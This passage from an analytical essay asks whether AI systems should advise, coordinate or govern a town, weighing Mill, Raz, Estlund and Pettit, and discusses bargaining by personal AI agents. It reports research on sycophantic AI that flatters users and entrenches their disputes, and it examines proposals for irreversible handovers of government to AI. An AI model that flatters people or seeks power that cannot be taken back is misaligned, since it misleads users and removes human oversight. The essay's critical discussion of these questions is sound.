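An AI's tendency to flatter may be a bigger problem than poor information. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that eleven AI models endorsed people's actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an AI. Those who got a flattering version were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship than those who got a more critical one, and rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right. They also trusted the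 AI more and rated its answers higher.

The experiment measured only what people said they would do, and the quarrels were fairly minor. Because both groups talked to an AI, it also does not show that AI advice is worse than none. But it does show how advice could make a dispute between neighbours harder to settle. If the drummer and the night worker each consulted a flattering assistant, both would probably become more certain they were right and less willing to compromise.

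A well-meaning system would avoid this, and might do better than friends who take sides. It could ask the drummer what it is like to sleep in the daytime. But if the town judged the system by residents' ratings, the town would unintentionally reward flattery. Sharma and colleagues found that users approved of the riskier conversations more often than average.

### Solving, advising, teaching and removing obstacles

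"Handling" a problem can mean several things, and the objections affect some of them much more than others.

| Kind of help | The carer's payment | The quarrel over the drums | The care home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving | File the claim | Set the practice hours | Choose the home |
| Advising | Tell the daughter she probably qualifies | Suggest a way to raise the subject | Compare fees and staffing |
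| Teaching | Explain the rules so she can claim alone next time | Help the neighbours practise listening | Ask what matters most to her and her father |
| Removing obstacles | Pay her without a form | Find a soundproofed room | Arrange a trial week and some paid care |

It is fine for an AI to solve a problem like the form, where the daughter wants the money and would lose almost nothing if someone else did the work. It is much worse for an AI to solve problems like the quarrel and the care home, where people's own promises and duties are part of the answer.

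Advice leaves the decision with the person. Mill would have liked a central source of advice, because he wanted power spread as widely as efficiency allowed but information collected at the centre and shared from there. A system with records of how thousands of noise disputes ended could tell the neighbours what had worked for others. But advice can gradually become a decision, as it did for the council that approved forty timetables without reading them. This is least likely if the system gives reasons, points out gaps in its information and leaves some options open.

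Teaching fits Mill's argument best, but people do not always want it. A daughter who has been up all night with her father needs the form filled in, and even thoughtful questions would be another burden. Teaching makes more sense for skills people will need repeatedly and cannot fully delegate, such as managing money or having a difficult conversation. The Turkish experiment suggests that hints can avoid much of the harm of ready-made answers, but not that AI teaching is better than ordinary practice.

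Removing obstacles is the easiest kind of help to defend, because it usually requires authority over an office rather than over the person being helped, and it leaves her choices to her. Even small changes can matter. Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli (2015) worked with the American tax authority to send new letters to about 35,000 people who had not claimed a tax credit despite an earlier notice. Simpler letters and a clear statement of the amount available led many more of them to claim.

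Some obstacles protect people, though. A waiting period before the daughter can sell her father's house may frustrate her, but it gives him time to object. An office that pays benefits without a form has to hold more information about people's lives. And even with the obstacles removed, people still have to make the hard choices, such as the one about the care home.

### Help that people can refuse

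Tocqueville's objection is much weaker when people can easily refuse the system's help, which requires another practical way to get what they want. If the benefits office closes its counter and accepts claims only through the AI, the daughter can refuse the help only by giving up the money. She should also be able to let the system file her claim without letting it read her letters to her brother.

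Even if no office requires anyone to use AI, people who refuse can be worse off because others use it. In Meng's model, people who use AI raise the standard of work that everybody else has to match. If every other applicant for a job uses AI to polish the application, someone who writes her own may not get the job. An employer could reduce this pressure by giving less weight to the written application and meeting more candidates.

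It is reasonable for the system to act without a request when people can easily reverse the result, and to ask first when they cannot. For example, the daughter can send back money the system pays her because she is owed it, but she cannot undo a message it sends to her estranged brother on her behalf.

People may choose help that is not good for them, as the experiments with flattery show. But adults may have good reasons to defer to the system. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as harmful in itself, and a tired person who asks the system to choose her holiday should get an answer. Even if she asks which care home it would choose for her father, a flat refusal would be paternalistic. The system could give its opinion, explain what it cannot know about him, and leave the booking to her.

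Some help should not depend on the consent of the person causing the danger, as with the gas valve that protects the father's neighbours. Young children also need adults to make some decisions for them. Because of these exceptions, it matters whose refusal counts. For the woman whose husband opens her post, the choice has to be hers alone. If the system needed the whole household's consent before answering her, her husband could cut her off from her only help.

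## Is self-government worth keeping if an AI governs better?

If local control is only a means to better services, a town should give it up once something else works better. To see whether self-government has any other value, suppose the river town's system does govern better. It gets better results on its own than the council does with its advice, and residents who look back on its decisions mostly agree that it served what they cared about. Innerarity (2024), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, doubts that an AI could take over in this way, and the town may indeed have no settled priorities until residents have argued about them. But supposing that it could lets us set aside the most familiar defence of democracy, which is that other kinds of government do worse.

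Epistocracy is rule by those who know best. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) sorts the objections to it into two kinds. Instrumental objections are about its consequences, such as greater inequality. Non-instrumental objections are that epistocracy is wrong even if its consequences are good, for example because it dominates people. An AI could answer many of the instrumental objections by governing well enough, but that alone would not answer the non-instrumental ones.

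### Mill's superhuman ruler

Mill discussed almost exactly this case in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), in reply to the common claim that a good despot would provide the best government. He argued that such a ruler would also have to be "all-seeing", knowing every district in detail and attending to them all in a 24-hour day. He then set this difficulty aside and imagined a man of "superhuman mental activity" managing all the affairs of a "mentally passive people".

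John Stuart Mill expected people ruled by a good despot to decline in two ways. They would stop thinking about public matters, because few people bother to think when their thinking can have no effect. They would also care less about one another, because people come to care about what they act for. Jury service, for example, makes people weigh interests other than their own. Mill thought a person with nothing to do for his country would not care for it. He also argued that people's interests are safe only when they can stand up for them. A well-meaning AI weakens this last argument, but the first two apply even if it makes every decision well.

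Mill thought a good despot might interfere more than a bad one, who may leave people alone once he has his pleasures. The good despot insists on teaching people to do their own business better. Mill's example was Colbert, the French minister whose regulations fixed how manufacturers had to make their goods. An AI system with plenty of computing power could go much further, such as by correcting every café's recipes.

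A kind despot could allow a free press and elected councils, but Mill thought this would only postpone the problem, because the public would eventually oppose something the despot wanted. If the river town's residents reject the system's flood plan, the system can either give way, in which case the residents are governing themselves, or go ahead and show them that their debates do not matter.

Mill's evidence for this decline was poor, consisting of ancient Athens and contemptuous generalisations about "Oriental" peoples. Better evidence supports a more modest claim. John Gastil and colleagues found that Americans who had rarely voted became somewhat more likely to vote after deliberating on a criminal jury. But most citizens of a modern democracy do little more than vote every few years, so Mill's argument supports juries and town councils better than national parliaments. A society could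 also keep its juries while an AI ran the tax office.

The system might even invent public tasks to keep residents in practice. But if it would overrule them whenever they were wrong, the tasks would only be exercises, and Mill thought people needed their decisions to have real effects. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, raises an objection that does not depend on effects on character. He thinks the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by AI, but that every form of epistocracy gives a people too little opportunity to build a record of moral achievement together. Residents who decide to take in refugees, for example, have done something good together, but they have only complied if the system decides for them. Giving residents this opportunity may harm other people, though, since a refugee whom the town turns away gains nothing from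 the residents' freedom to choose otherwise.

### When it makes sense to obey

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting his will to another's. His answer, the service conception of authority, starts from reasons people already have. For example, a driver has reason to avoid a crash whether or not there is a speed limit. An authority should base its orders on reasons like these. It is normally justified if people would conform to their own reasons better by following its orders than their own judgement. Raz called this the normal justification thesis.

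On this view, an order replaces a person's judgement on the matter instead of becoming one more reason to weigh. Suppose a resident faces 100 yes-or-no questions about whether the river is safe to swim in. She would get 70 right, the system would get 90 right, and their mistakes would be unrelated. They would disagree on about 34 questions, and the system would be right on about 27 of those. If she followed the system only when she agreed with it, she would still get just 70 right, so she benefits from its better judgement only if she follows it when she thinks it is wrong.

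Raz added a second requirement, the independence condition. *The Service Conception* explains that this condition limits authority to matters where it is better to conform to one's reasons than to decide for oneself. Choosing whom to marry is a clear exception, because even a perfect matchmaker should not have the power to order people to marry.

Under the two conditions, the system's authority varies by subject and by person. Raz wrote that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, and that a villager who had always lived beside a river might not be subject to it on the care of that river.

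| Decision | Would obeying the system serve people's own reasons better? | Does deciding for oneself matter more? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a medicine is safe | Yes for most people, perhaps not for a pharmacologist | Rarely |
| When to leave before a flood | Yes for a newcomer, less clearly for someone who has watched the river for fifty years | No, especially with children in the house |
| When to practise the drums | Perhaps | Largely, since the neighbours have to keep the bargain |
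| Which care home to choose | Perhaps | Yes, for the father and his daughter |

Specyal's master's thesis on Raz points out that legal systems claim authority over all behaviour, but that the independence condition prevents them from having it. An AI with an unlimited mandate would have the same problem, however wise it was. Raz also thought people must be able to know that an authority meets his conditions. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) doubts that they can know this when the authority is far more capable than they are.

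*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* objects that the normal justification thesis does not explain when a democratic government is legitimate. If two governments decide equally well, but one won an election and the other seized power, the thesis alone does not distinguish between them. It also seems to give too many people authority. If someone would be richer by following a financial adviser's tips, she has a reason to take them, but the adviser has not gained a right to give her orders.

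The independence condition may also protect private choices better than political ones. The daughter chooses the care home herself, but with one vote among 4,000 she hardly decides the bus timetable for herself. Anyone defending political self-government therefore has to explain why it matters that residents decide together when each has so little influence.

### Does knowing better give a right to rule?

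The political scientist Robert Dahl gave one of the best-known replies to Plato's proposal that specially trained guardians should rule. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he argued that guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and a reliable desire for the common good, and that no group could be trusted to have all three. He also presumed that adults are the best judges of their own interests unless someone shows otherwise. In an earlier book, he extended this reasoning to nuclear weapons, where the pressure to defer to experts is especially strong. He thought that knowing more than voters about missiles did not qualify strategists to decide how many deaths to risk for which ends.

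Supposing that the AI governs better weakens Dahl's argument more than any of the others. Dahl argued that good guardians do not exist, but the river town is assumed to have one. His presumption about adults' interests can also be rebutted, and in many cases residents' own verdicts on the system's record would rebut it. The system would still have to meet a burden of proof separately for each kind of decision.

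The philosopher David Estlund's argument against rule by experts applies even if perfect guardians exist. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he accepts that political questions can have right answers and that some people know them better than others. But he denies that those people should therefore rule, an inference he calls the expert/boss fallacy. For example, a doctor may be right that a patient should stop smoking, but that doesn't give her the right to lock him in until he does.

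Estlund's argument also assumes that nobody may coerce people without a justification that all reasonable points of view can accept. Any test for identifying the wisest ruler will then be open to reasonable objection. Suppose philosophers examine the system and rate its moral judgement above that of any human. A devout resident might accept all of the system's claims about floods but reject the philosophers' examination if it gave no weight to scripture. In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff also denies that superior knowledge is enough to justify political authority, and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* notes that he does not doubt that experts exist.

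The philosopher Thomas Mulligan objects that Estlund's test would rule out every plausible form of government, including democracy. Some thoughtful people reject majority rule, so by the same reasoning majorities may not coerce them. Estlund can answer that democracy has less to justify because it doesn't rank anyone's judgement above anyone else's. But a majority that closes a bus route still imposes its judgement on the passengers who wanted to keep the route. Estlund therefore has to explain why only some objections count as reasonable, and Mulligan thinks the whole approach needs a better definition of "reasonable".

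Estlund's objection still applies when the system's decisions are better by every resident's own standards. If every resident recognised this each time, the system could just advise them, and they would follow its advice. It needs authority only when somebody disagrees, and Estlund thinks it owes that person a justification.

### Equality that people can see

The philosopher Thomas Christiano starts from the idea that a just society advances everyone's interests equally. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he adds that people disagree about what justice requires, make mistakes, and tend to interpret other people's interests in their own favour. A government must therefore treat people as equals in a way they can see. Christiano argues that democracy does this because everyone can see that each person has an equal say.

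Rule by AI could meet the demand for equality in Christiano's argument by giving no resident any power. That might be more equal than a council that listens mainly to the richest families. The reply is that people have an interest in making their judgement count, and a system that gives nobody a say does not advance that interest. But the argument then depends on the claim that having a say is valuable, as well as on equality. It is much stronger if a company or a few officials can give the system instructions, because the other residents would then be visibly unequal to them.

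The requirement also applies to individual decisions. Suppose the system refuses the daughter's father a place in a public care home because people with similar records have done badly there. That is a fact about other people, and to see whether the town has treated him as an equal, she needs a reason that connects his own case to rules the town adopted. An opaque system might still be acceptable for some steps, such as estimating demand, if the town openly decided to use it, gave its reasons, and let residents appeal to people who could explain a decision.

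Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, similarly argues that anyone who uses algorithms to govern must follow proper procedures and have the authority to use that power, and that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell that both conditions are met. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary, *Algorithms and the justification of power*, stresses his view that using power for the right purpose is not enough. So even if an AI system produced a perfect bus timetable, it would still matter who authorised the system to set it.

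Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks that complaints about opacity rely too much on standards for human rulers. He holds that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of people's rights and of the government's obligations to them. An algorithm does not seem to have these obligations in the same sense, so its critics need other grounds. This may be right about the algorithm, but the people who install it and enforce its decisions still have obligations to residents. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that without justifications, identifiable authors and a real chance of reconsideration, algorithmic government becomes "governance by no one". The town can avoid that by naming an office that answers for each decision, although this does not give residents' votes more influence.

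### A kindly master

Mill wrote that people under an indulgent despot could never forget that they held their liberty "on sufferance". The philosopher Philip Pettit built a theory of freedom on this idea. He defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to anyone's unchecked power to interfere, even if that person never uses it. One of his examples is Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband dotes on her and lets her do almost anything she likes. Pettit concludes that she is still not free, because law and custom allow her husband to stop her whenever he chooses.

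*Digital Domination* (2025) explains that a master can control a slave without interfering, because the slave expects the master to step in if displeased and adjusts his behaviour in advance. A café owner might similarly avoid criticising a system that could cancel her licence. Pettit doesn't object to all interference. He thinks a government can tax people without dominating them if they share equal control over the government. *Digital Domination* describes his remedy for domination as "antipower", a reciprocal power over those who govern.

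The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think Pettit misdescribes freedom. In their view, freedom depends on how likely interference is and which options it would close. If the river town's system is certain never to punish criticism, and the café owner knows this, she can say whatever she likes. On this account, the system's good character protects her as well as a court would.

Pettit has to answer that a person governed by a kind AI system is still in an objectionable position, because her position depends on the system's will. This is convincing only if status matters even when it has no further effects, and people's intuitions about that differ. Many would object to being someone's property even if they were guaranteed perfect treatment. But they may object partly because they associate slavery with cruelty and contempt, which a kind system would not show.

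Thomas Simpson raised another problem in 2017. If the mere capacity to interfere is domination, everybody is always dominated, because enough of a person's neighbours could always join together and overpower him. One answer is that scattered neighbours have no common will until they organise. This answer helps people who object to AI rule, because an AI administrative system already has a single will and the means to carry it out.

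On Pettit's argument, whether the system dominates residents depends more on whether they can dismiss it than on how many jobs it does. A system that nobody could dismiss would dominate them even if it only ran the library, while a town that could dismiss the system at any time might let it run the buses, the flood gates and the waiting lists without being dominated.

### Judging governments by results

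Instrumentalists think only its results can justify political power. The philosopher Richard Arneson argues that voting gives people a share of power over others, and that nobody has a basic right to such power. Parents may make decisions for a child only because this protects the child. He thinks voters and officials likewise need to show that their power protects people's basic rights and interests better than any alternative would. If rule by AI protected these best, he would have no reason in principle to prefer democracy.

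In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that bad government wrongs people. If a jury ignores the evidence and convicts a defendant, the defendant can complain even if the jury represents the community perfectly. Brennan thinks citizens have a similar complaint against voters who choose a government carelessly. He proposes letting only competent citizens vote, and considers this less unjust in itself than letting every adult vote. Rule by AI need not rank some citizens above others, as his proposal does.

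People also accept the authority of unelected experts when it is narrow and can be taken back. The Bank of England has set British interest rates since 1997, and few people want to vote on them, but elected ministers set its inflation target and Parliament can change its powers. In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) argues that if the case for replacing general parliaments with separate single-issue legislatures succeeded, it could also support decisions by advanced AI. But public acceptance of the Bank's limited role is weak evidence that people would accept an AI that governed everything.

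In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Matthew Adelstein (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) goes much further, arguing that AIs should make most high-stakes decisions because they could become more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people. He compares this to representative democracy, in which voters already hand power to others. He would first require strong evidence that the AIs have good motives, a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company, and a willingness to revise their values in response to argument. He answers the objection that this would disenfranchise humans by saying that, on several plausible views, a decision-making system is only as good as its decisions. He also suggests a compromise in which people keep a role in the decisions they care about most.

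Voters can remove their representatives, so the comparison with representative democracy works only if people can remove the AI too. Much of Adelstein's case also depends on a distant future with enormous numbers of digital minds, in which small mistakes by human rulers would do great harm. That part of the case has little bearing on who should run local services such as a town's buses.

Instrumentalists have to decide what counts as a result. If residents would rather run their own buses, even if journeys took slightly longer, a system that serves them by their own standards must count that preference, which might mean handing the buses back. Arneson could accept this reasoning, since it treats self-government as one good among others. The disagreement is then about how much of those other goods a society should give up for self-government.

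### How many deaths could self-government justify?

Bad decisions by elected governments have sometimes led to many deaths. South Africa's government under President Thabo Mbeki, who questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, was slow to provide effective drugs. In 2008, Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated that between 2000 and 2005 the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths and to 35,000 babies being born with HIV. That is about one death a year for every 800 people. Voters re-elected Mbeki's party with a large majority in 2004, during this period.

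If a reliable AI had controlled the supply of these drugs, most of those people might have lived. It is hard to see how self-government could be worth so many deaths, especially to those who died. But saving them did not require taking every decision away from South Africans. Campaigners sued the government, and in 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered it to provide a drug that reduces the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby. The judges were unelected, but they enforced one right, in a case that citizens had organised.

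Suppose the river town would have four avoidable deaths in ten years if the council acted alone, one if the council had the system's advice, and none if the system were in charge. Keeping self-government would then mean one extra death in ten years rather than four, because the council could still use the system's advice. Among 5,000 residents, that is a yearly risk of 1 in 50,000 each, slightly lower than the average person's risk of dying on Britain's roads. People accept a risk like that to visit friends, so adults could reasonably accept it to govern their own town.

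If the council's mistakes caused ten avoidable deaths a year, the answer would change. Over an 80-year life, about one resident in seven would die from them. Nobody could reasonably ask people to accept that to keep the council. Mill himself allowed a temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency, provided that the dictator used his power to remove the obstacles to freedom.

It also matters who bears the risk, as it did when the lower town spent its flood grant on a fountain. If the one death in ten years is always among children and outvoted tenants on the low ground, the majority is risking other people's lives to keep its self-government, and it needs a much better reason for that than it would need to risk its own.

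Transferring a narrow power often saves most of the lives that transferring every power would. If nine tenths of the risk comes from late evacuations, the town could let the system sound the alarm and close the flooded roads. The town would then lose one life a century by keeping every other decision. Similarly, to address poverty, the system could guarantee everyone a minimum income while the council controls the rest of the budget. Preventable deaths are therefore a strong reason to transfer the decisions that cause them, but a much weaker reason to transfer all the others.

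### Can people vote to hand over power?

A town might try to settle these disagreements by voting to let the system govern permanently. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) holds that rightful authority must come from the people subject to it, which seems to favour a vote. But it also holds that they have a right to disobey systems that exceed their bounds, and a permanent handover would remove that right.

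Suppose 60 per cent of voters choose to hand government over to an AI system. The other 40 per cent have not consented, so the result binds them only if majority decisions have authority. On Christiano's account, that authority comes from each person's equal say, so it is doubtful that it extends to a decision that ends everyone's say. Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, asks whether democracy is required "even if voters would decide against democracy". The vote does not settle the matter for an instrumentalist either, because on that view the system's authority depends on how well it would govern, whether or not people voted for it.

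A vote can do more to justify handing government to an AI if residents can reverse the decision. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimacy depends on conditional authorisation among relative equals, and that deference to a supposedly superintelligent agent would become unconditional because nobody would feel qualified to resist it. This worry is reasonable but overstated, since patients dismiss surgeons whose work they could never do themselves, as long as they can find another. Residents may still find it hard to judge when to dismiss a governor far more capable than they are.

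A podcast from Forethought, a research organisation, discusses whether people should be able to take power back from AIs or should "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to hear the Sirens safely. Giving up the ability to take power back could stop residents from dismissing a good system in a panic after one unpopular decision. But a permanent handover would also bind people who had not yet been born, whereas Odysseus bound only himself and his crew released him once they had passed the Sirens.

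Thomas Jefferson raised this problem in a letter to James Madison in 1789. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in a little under 19 years, and argued that no law or constitution should last longer than that without renewal. People now live longer, but the winners of a vote can stop being a majority of adults much sooner. Suppose the river town has equal numbers of residents at every age from 18 to 82, everyone dies at 82, and nobody moves. The surviving members of the 60 per cent who voted yes will be less than half of the adult population after about 11 years.

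Madison replied that the living also inherit improvements from the dead, and may owe something in return. He feared that if laws kept expiring, property and government would become unstable. Most people live under a constitution they never voted for. Few of them think this alone makes it void, but they can usually amend it.

Refusing the handover also affects later residents, who had no say in it. A child born on the low ground may die in a flood because the council neglected the defences and earlier residents wanted to keep their vote. But if the town keeps the power to decide, that child's generation can still hand it to the system later, whereas they could not reverse a permanent handover.

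## Could many smaller AI systems do the coordinating?

A town can use AI heavily without putting one system in charge. Each resident could have an AI agent that bargains with other people's agents, each community could run its own small system, or an AI could help residents reach an agreement and leave the decision to them. Central coordination produced gains on the roads and in kidney exchange, so any of these arrangements would need another way to achieve them.

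### Bargaining by personal agents

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people could settle spillovers through private deals if bargaining cost nothing. Suppose playing the drums in the afternoon is worth 30 a week to the drummer, and quiet is worth 50 to the night worker. If the law lets the drummer play, the night worker can pay him between 30 and 50 to stop, and both are better off. If the law gives the night worker a right to quiet, the drummer won't pay the 50 or more it would take to change her mind, so the afternoons are quiet either way. If a soundproofed room costs 20 a week and suits the drummer just as well, they will use it under either rule, and the law only determines who pays for it.

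Coase knew that bargaining has transaction costs, because people have to find one another, agree on terms and make sure that everyone keeps to them. These costs are why a factory rarely negotiates with 10,000 neighbours. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier (2025) argues that AI could make these costs very small. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an agent that learns what they care about and makes small deals for them all day.

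One of his examples is a delivery truck choosing a route. To add some numbers, suppose 20 households live on a street. One has a child with asthma, and its agent asks for $2 from each diesel truck that passes. The other 19 households ask for 10 cents each, so the total fee is $3.90. If a detour would cost $3 in time and fuel, as on an ordinary day, the truck's agent takes it. If the delivery is urgent and the detour would cost $8, the agent pays the fee. Without any rule, the truck would use the street on ordinary days too, doing $3.90 of harm to save $3. A ban would force it to take the $8 detour on urgent days to avoid $3.90 of harm. The households' agents could also waive their fees for a neighbour in labour on the way to hospital.

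This works only if households ask for roughly enough to make up for the harm from the fumes. Exaggeration is a bigger problem when a project needs everyone's agreement, because each person can hold out for most of the profit. Suppose a developer would pay up to $150,000 in total to the ten homeowners around a building site. Nine would accept $5,000 each, and the tenth would accept $12,000. The building would do $57,000 of harm, but any one homeowner could block it by demanding too much.

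Krier proposes a voluntary bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment he would accept, and software turns these claims into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier writes that exaggerating would not increase an owner's payment, because everyone receives the same price. But if all ten must agree, that price has to be at least the highest claim, which is $12,000. Any owner who claimed $15,000 would raise everyone's payment to that amount, and the developer would still accept. The club could prevent this by fixing a price that no claim can affect. But at $10,000 each, the tenth owner, who wants at least $12,000, would refuse, and a worthwhile project would fail.

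He also suggests charging owners a regular fee in proportion to the price they claim, an idea that goes back to the economist Arnold Harberger. At 1 per cent a year, an owner who claimed $10 million to block a building would owe $100,000 annually. The fee discourages bluffing, but it also charges people who really do value their street that highly. Krier would also make owners who veto a project compensate those who would have gained from it, such as renters. With these charges, the bargaining is no longer purely voluntary, because people owe money for refusing a deal and somebody needs the authority to collect it.

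### Agents in markets

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) examine how such agents would affect ordinary markets. They expect agents to make it easier to search, communicate and make contracts. They also expect new kinds of market to become possible, because agents can easily find out what people want and check who they are. But they expect congestion and prices that are harder to compare as well, and they consider the overall effect on welfare an open question.

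Effort limits how many requests people make, and congestion arises when AI agents remove that limit. Suppose 100 people are looking for work and 50 employers each have a vacancy. If writing an application takes an evening, each person might send five, and an employer receives ten on average. If agents write the applications, everyone can apply everywhere, and each employer receives 100. Employers also learn less from each application, since applying no longer shows that someone particularly wants the job.

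In slides for the same work, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) observe that AI could greatly reduce transaction costs because many of them are labour costs. As a counterexample, they mention the novelist Kurt Vonnegut's essay about going out to buy an envelope. He could have ordered a boxful, but he enjoyed meeting people on the way. Similarly, two neighbours whose agents settle every disagreement would save time but might never get to know each other.

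According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), the analysis builds on Coase's 1937 theory of why firms exist. A firm directs its employees because a separate contract for every task would cost more. If contracts become cheap, a town might buy each bus journey from independent drivers instead of planning a timetable. But AI also makes central direction cheaper, as computers did for American retail chains, so lower bargaining costs do not necessarily favour decentralisation.

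Early experiments have had mixed results. In November 2025, researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University published tests of Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' agents ordered from businesses' agents. The best models came close to the optimal result when the search tool gave them good options, but they did much worse as the number of options grew. All of them tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times more valuable to a business than better quality. Newer models may have less of this bias.

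In a trial Anthropic described in April 2026, 69 of its employees let agents buy and sell their belongings for them. The agents completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In some rounds, some employees were given a weaker model without knowing it. Those employees got worse deals on average but did not seem to notice. Krier points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and hopes that agents will be similar. If agents differ in quality, however, people with worse ones may not know that they are at a disadvantage.

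### Why some good deals would still fail

Even perfect agents with unlimited communication would miss some worthwhile deals. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers a buyer and a seller who each know what an item is worth to themselves but not to the other. Either can walk away, and no outsider adds money. If the ranges of their possible values overlap, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that they trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

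The proof covers every bargaining procedure, including ones nobody has invented, because each has an equivalent in which both sides honestly report their values to a coordinator, who then applies fixed rules. So it is enough to show that no such coordinator, including an AI mediator, can succeed.

Suppose the night worker wants to buy a quiet afternoon from the drummer. Its value to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, where 1 might stand for $100. The drummer's cost of giving up his practice is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If they made a deal whenever her value was higher than his cost, the average gain would be 1/6, counting occasions without a deal as zero.

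The coordinator has to leave the night worker some of the gain to keep her honest. If her value is v and she reports it truthfully, she gets a deal with probability v, the chance that the drummer's cost is lower. If quiet became slightly more valuable to her, she could still report v and keep the extra value each time a deal went through. Reporting truthfully must leave her at least as well off, so her expected gain must rise at the rate v. It starts at zero when v = 0 and reaches v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all her possible values. This is the whole expected gain from coordinating. The drummer needs the same amount for the same reason, so together they need twice the gain available.

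No voluntary, self-financing procedure can do better here than one that completes the deal only when her value exceeds his cost by at least 1/4. A simple game achieves this. Each names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if hers is higher. She offers less than her value, and he asks for more than his cost. If quiet is worth $60 to her and practice is worth $45 to him, she offers about $48 and he asks for $55, so they miss a deal that would have gained them $15 in total.

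This procedure misses 7/16 of the worthwhile deals, or about 44 per cent, but those deals have the smallest gains. The average gain is 9/64, about 84 per cent of the possible 1/6. Agents cannot do better by talking faster or longer, because the calculation already assumes that communication takes no time or effort. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) therefore describes private information as a basic transaction cost in itself.

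Still, 84 per cent is good compared with a blanket rule. If the town banned drumming in every such case, the losses to keen drummers would on average cancel out the gains to tired neighbours. A simpler option is for the town to suggest a standard price of $50 for a quiet afternoon, with the deal going ahead only if both neighbours accept. In this example, they would get 75 per cent of the possible gains, only about nine percentage points less than with sophisticated bargaining, and they wouldn't need to haggle or have a reason to lie.

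The losses also shrink in markets with many buyers and sellers. *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, a textbook chapter, calls the problem "a small-numbers issue", because someone who asks too much loses the sale to a competitor. Agents could therefore do very well at trading parking spaces. But competition does not help when a project needs everyone's consent, because no other household can consent in place of one that refuses. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that if the cost of such a project grows with the number of people, the chance of voluntary agreement can fall towards zero as the group gets larger, even when the project is clearly worthwhile.

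An outsider could pay people to be honest. In the example, the subsidy would average 1/6 for each pair of neighbours, which equals the average total gain from their deals. The neighbours would receive the money, so it would not be wasted, but taxpayers would have to provide it.

AI could make some values less private. For instance, the night worker's agent could share records of how badly she sleeps, but no record shows how much the drummer enjoys drumming. A town could require all agents to tell the truth, but the drummer could still mislead his own agent. This requirement would also conflict with Krier's aim of giving everyone a loyal advocate, because a loyal agent would sometimes hold out for a better price.

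### Money, rights and power

Krier accepts that bargaining depends on what people start with. A poor farmer might accept a low price for letting a factory pollute his land because he needs cash, even if the pollution harms him as much as it would anyone else. If residents of a rich street ask $10 for each truck and residents of a poor street ask $2, the trucks will use the poor street. The residents there at least receive some money, but the children who breathe the fumes had no part in the deal.

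Exercising a right to refuse can also cost money. In another of Krier's examples, a health insurer's agent looks at what someone eats and offers her a lower premium if her own agent discourages sugary purchases. She can refuse, but someone struggling to pay the premium has much more reason to let the insurer see her shopping than someone who isn't.

One of his remedies is for governments to give everyone a basic agent or an allowance of computing power. Another is to settle commercial matters, such as delivery routes, by payment and give each person an equal vote on community values, such as the character of a neighbourhood. This could protect poorer residents from being outbid, but somebody must first decide which matters go to a vote. That is difficult when people classify the same matter differently, as with the truck route, which the delivery company considers a commercial matter and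 the parents consider a matter of health.

Before any bargaining starts, there must also be a default rule about who holds the right. In Coase's simplest case, the drumming stops whoever holds it, but the drummer is at least 30 a week richer if he does. The default can change the outcome as well, because people often demand more to give up a right than they would pay to get it. The night worker might pay at most 25 for quiet because that is all she can afford, yet refuse 50 to give it up. Krier therefore calls the initial allocation of rights a constitutional choice, to be made through democratic politics. He would start from the rights that courts have built up over centuries.

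In the flood barrier case, this choice determines which town pays. If the river town may send water downstream freely, the lower town, which is the poorer of the two, has to pay for protection. If the lower town has a right not to be flooded, the river town has to buy its consent. The agents could negotiate under either rule, but they could not determine which rule was right.

Krier also concedes, crediting Acemoglu, that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to use it later, because nobody above them can enforce the promise. Suppose a national government persuades the lower town to accept more floodwater in return for payments over 30 years. Once the barrier is up, the government can stop paying. Krier hopes that automated audits and public records of deals would make breaking such promises more politically damaging. That may help where voters and judges can act on what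 the audits find, but a government that controls the courts and the auditors could ignore those findings.

### Communities that share a resource

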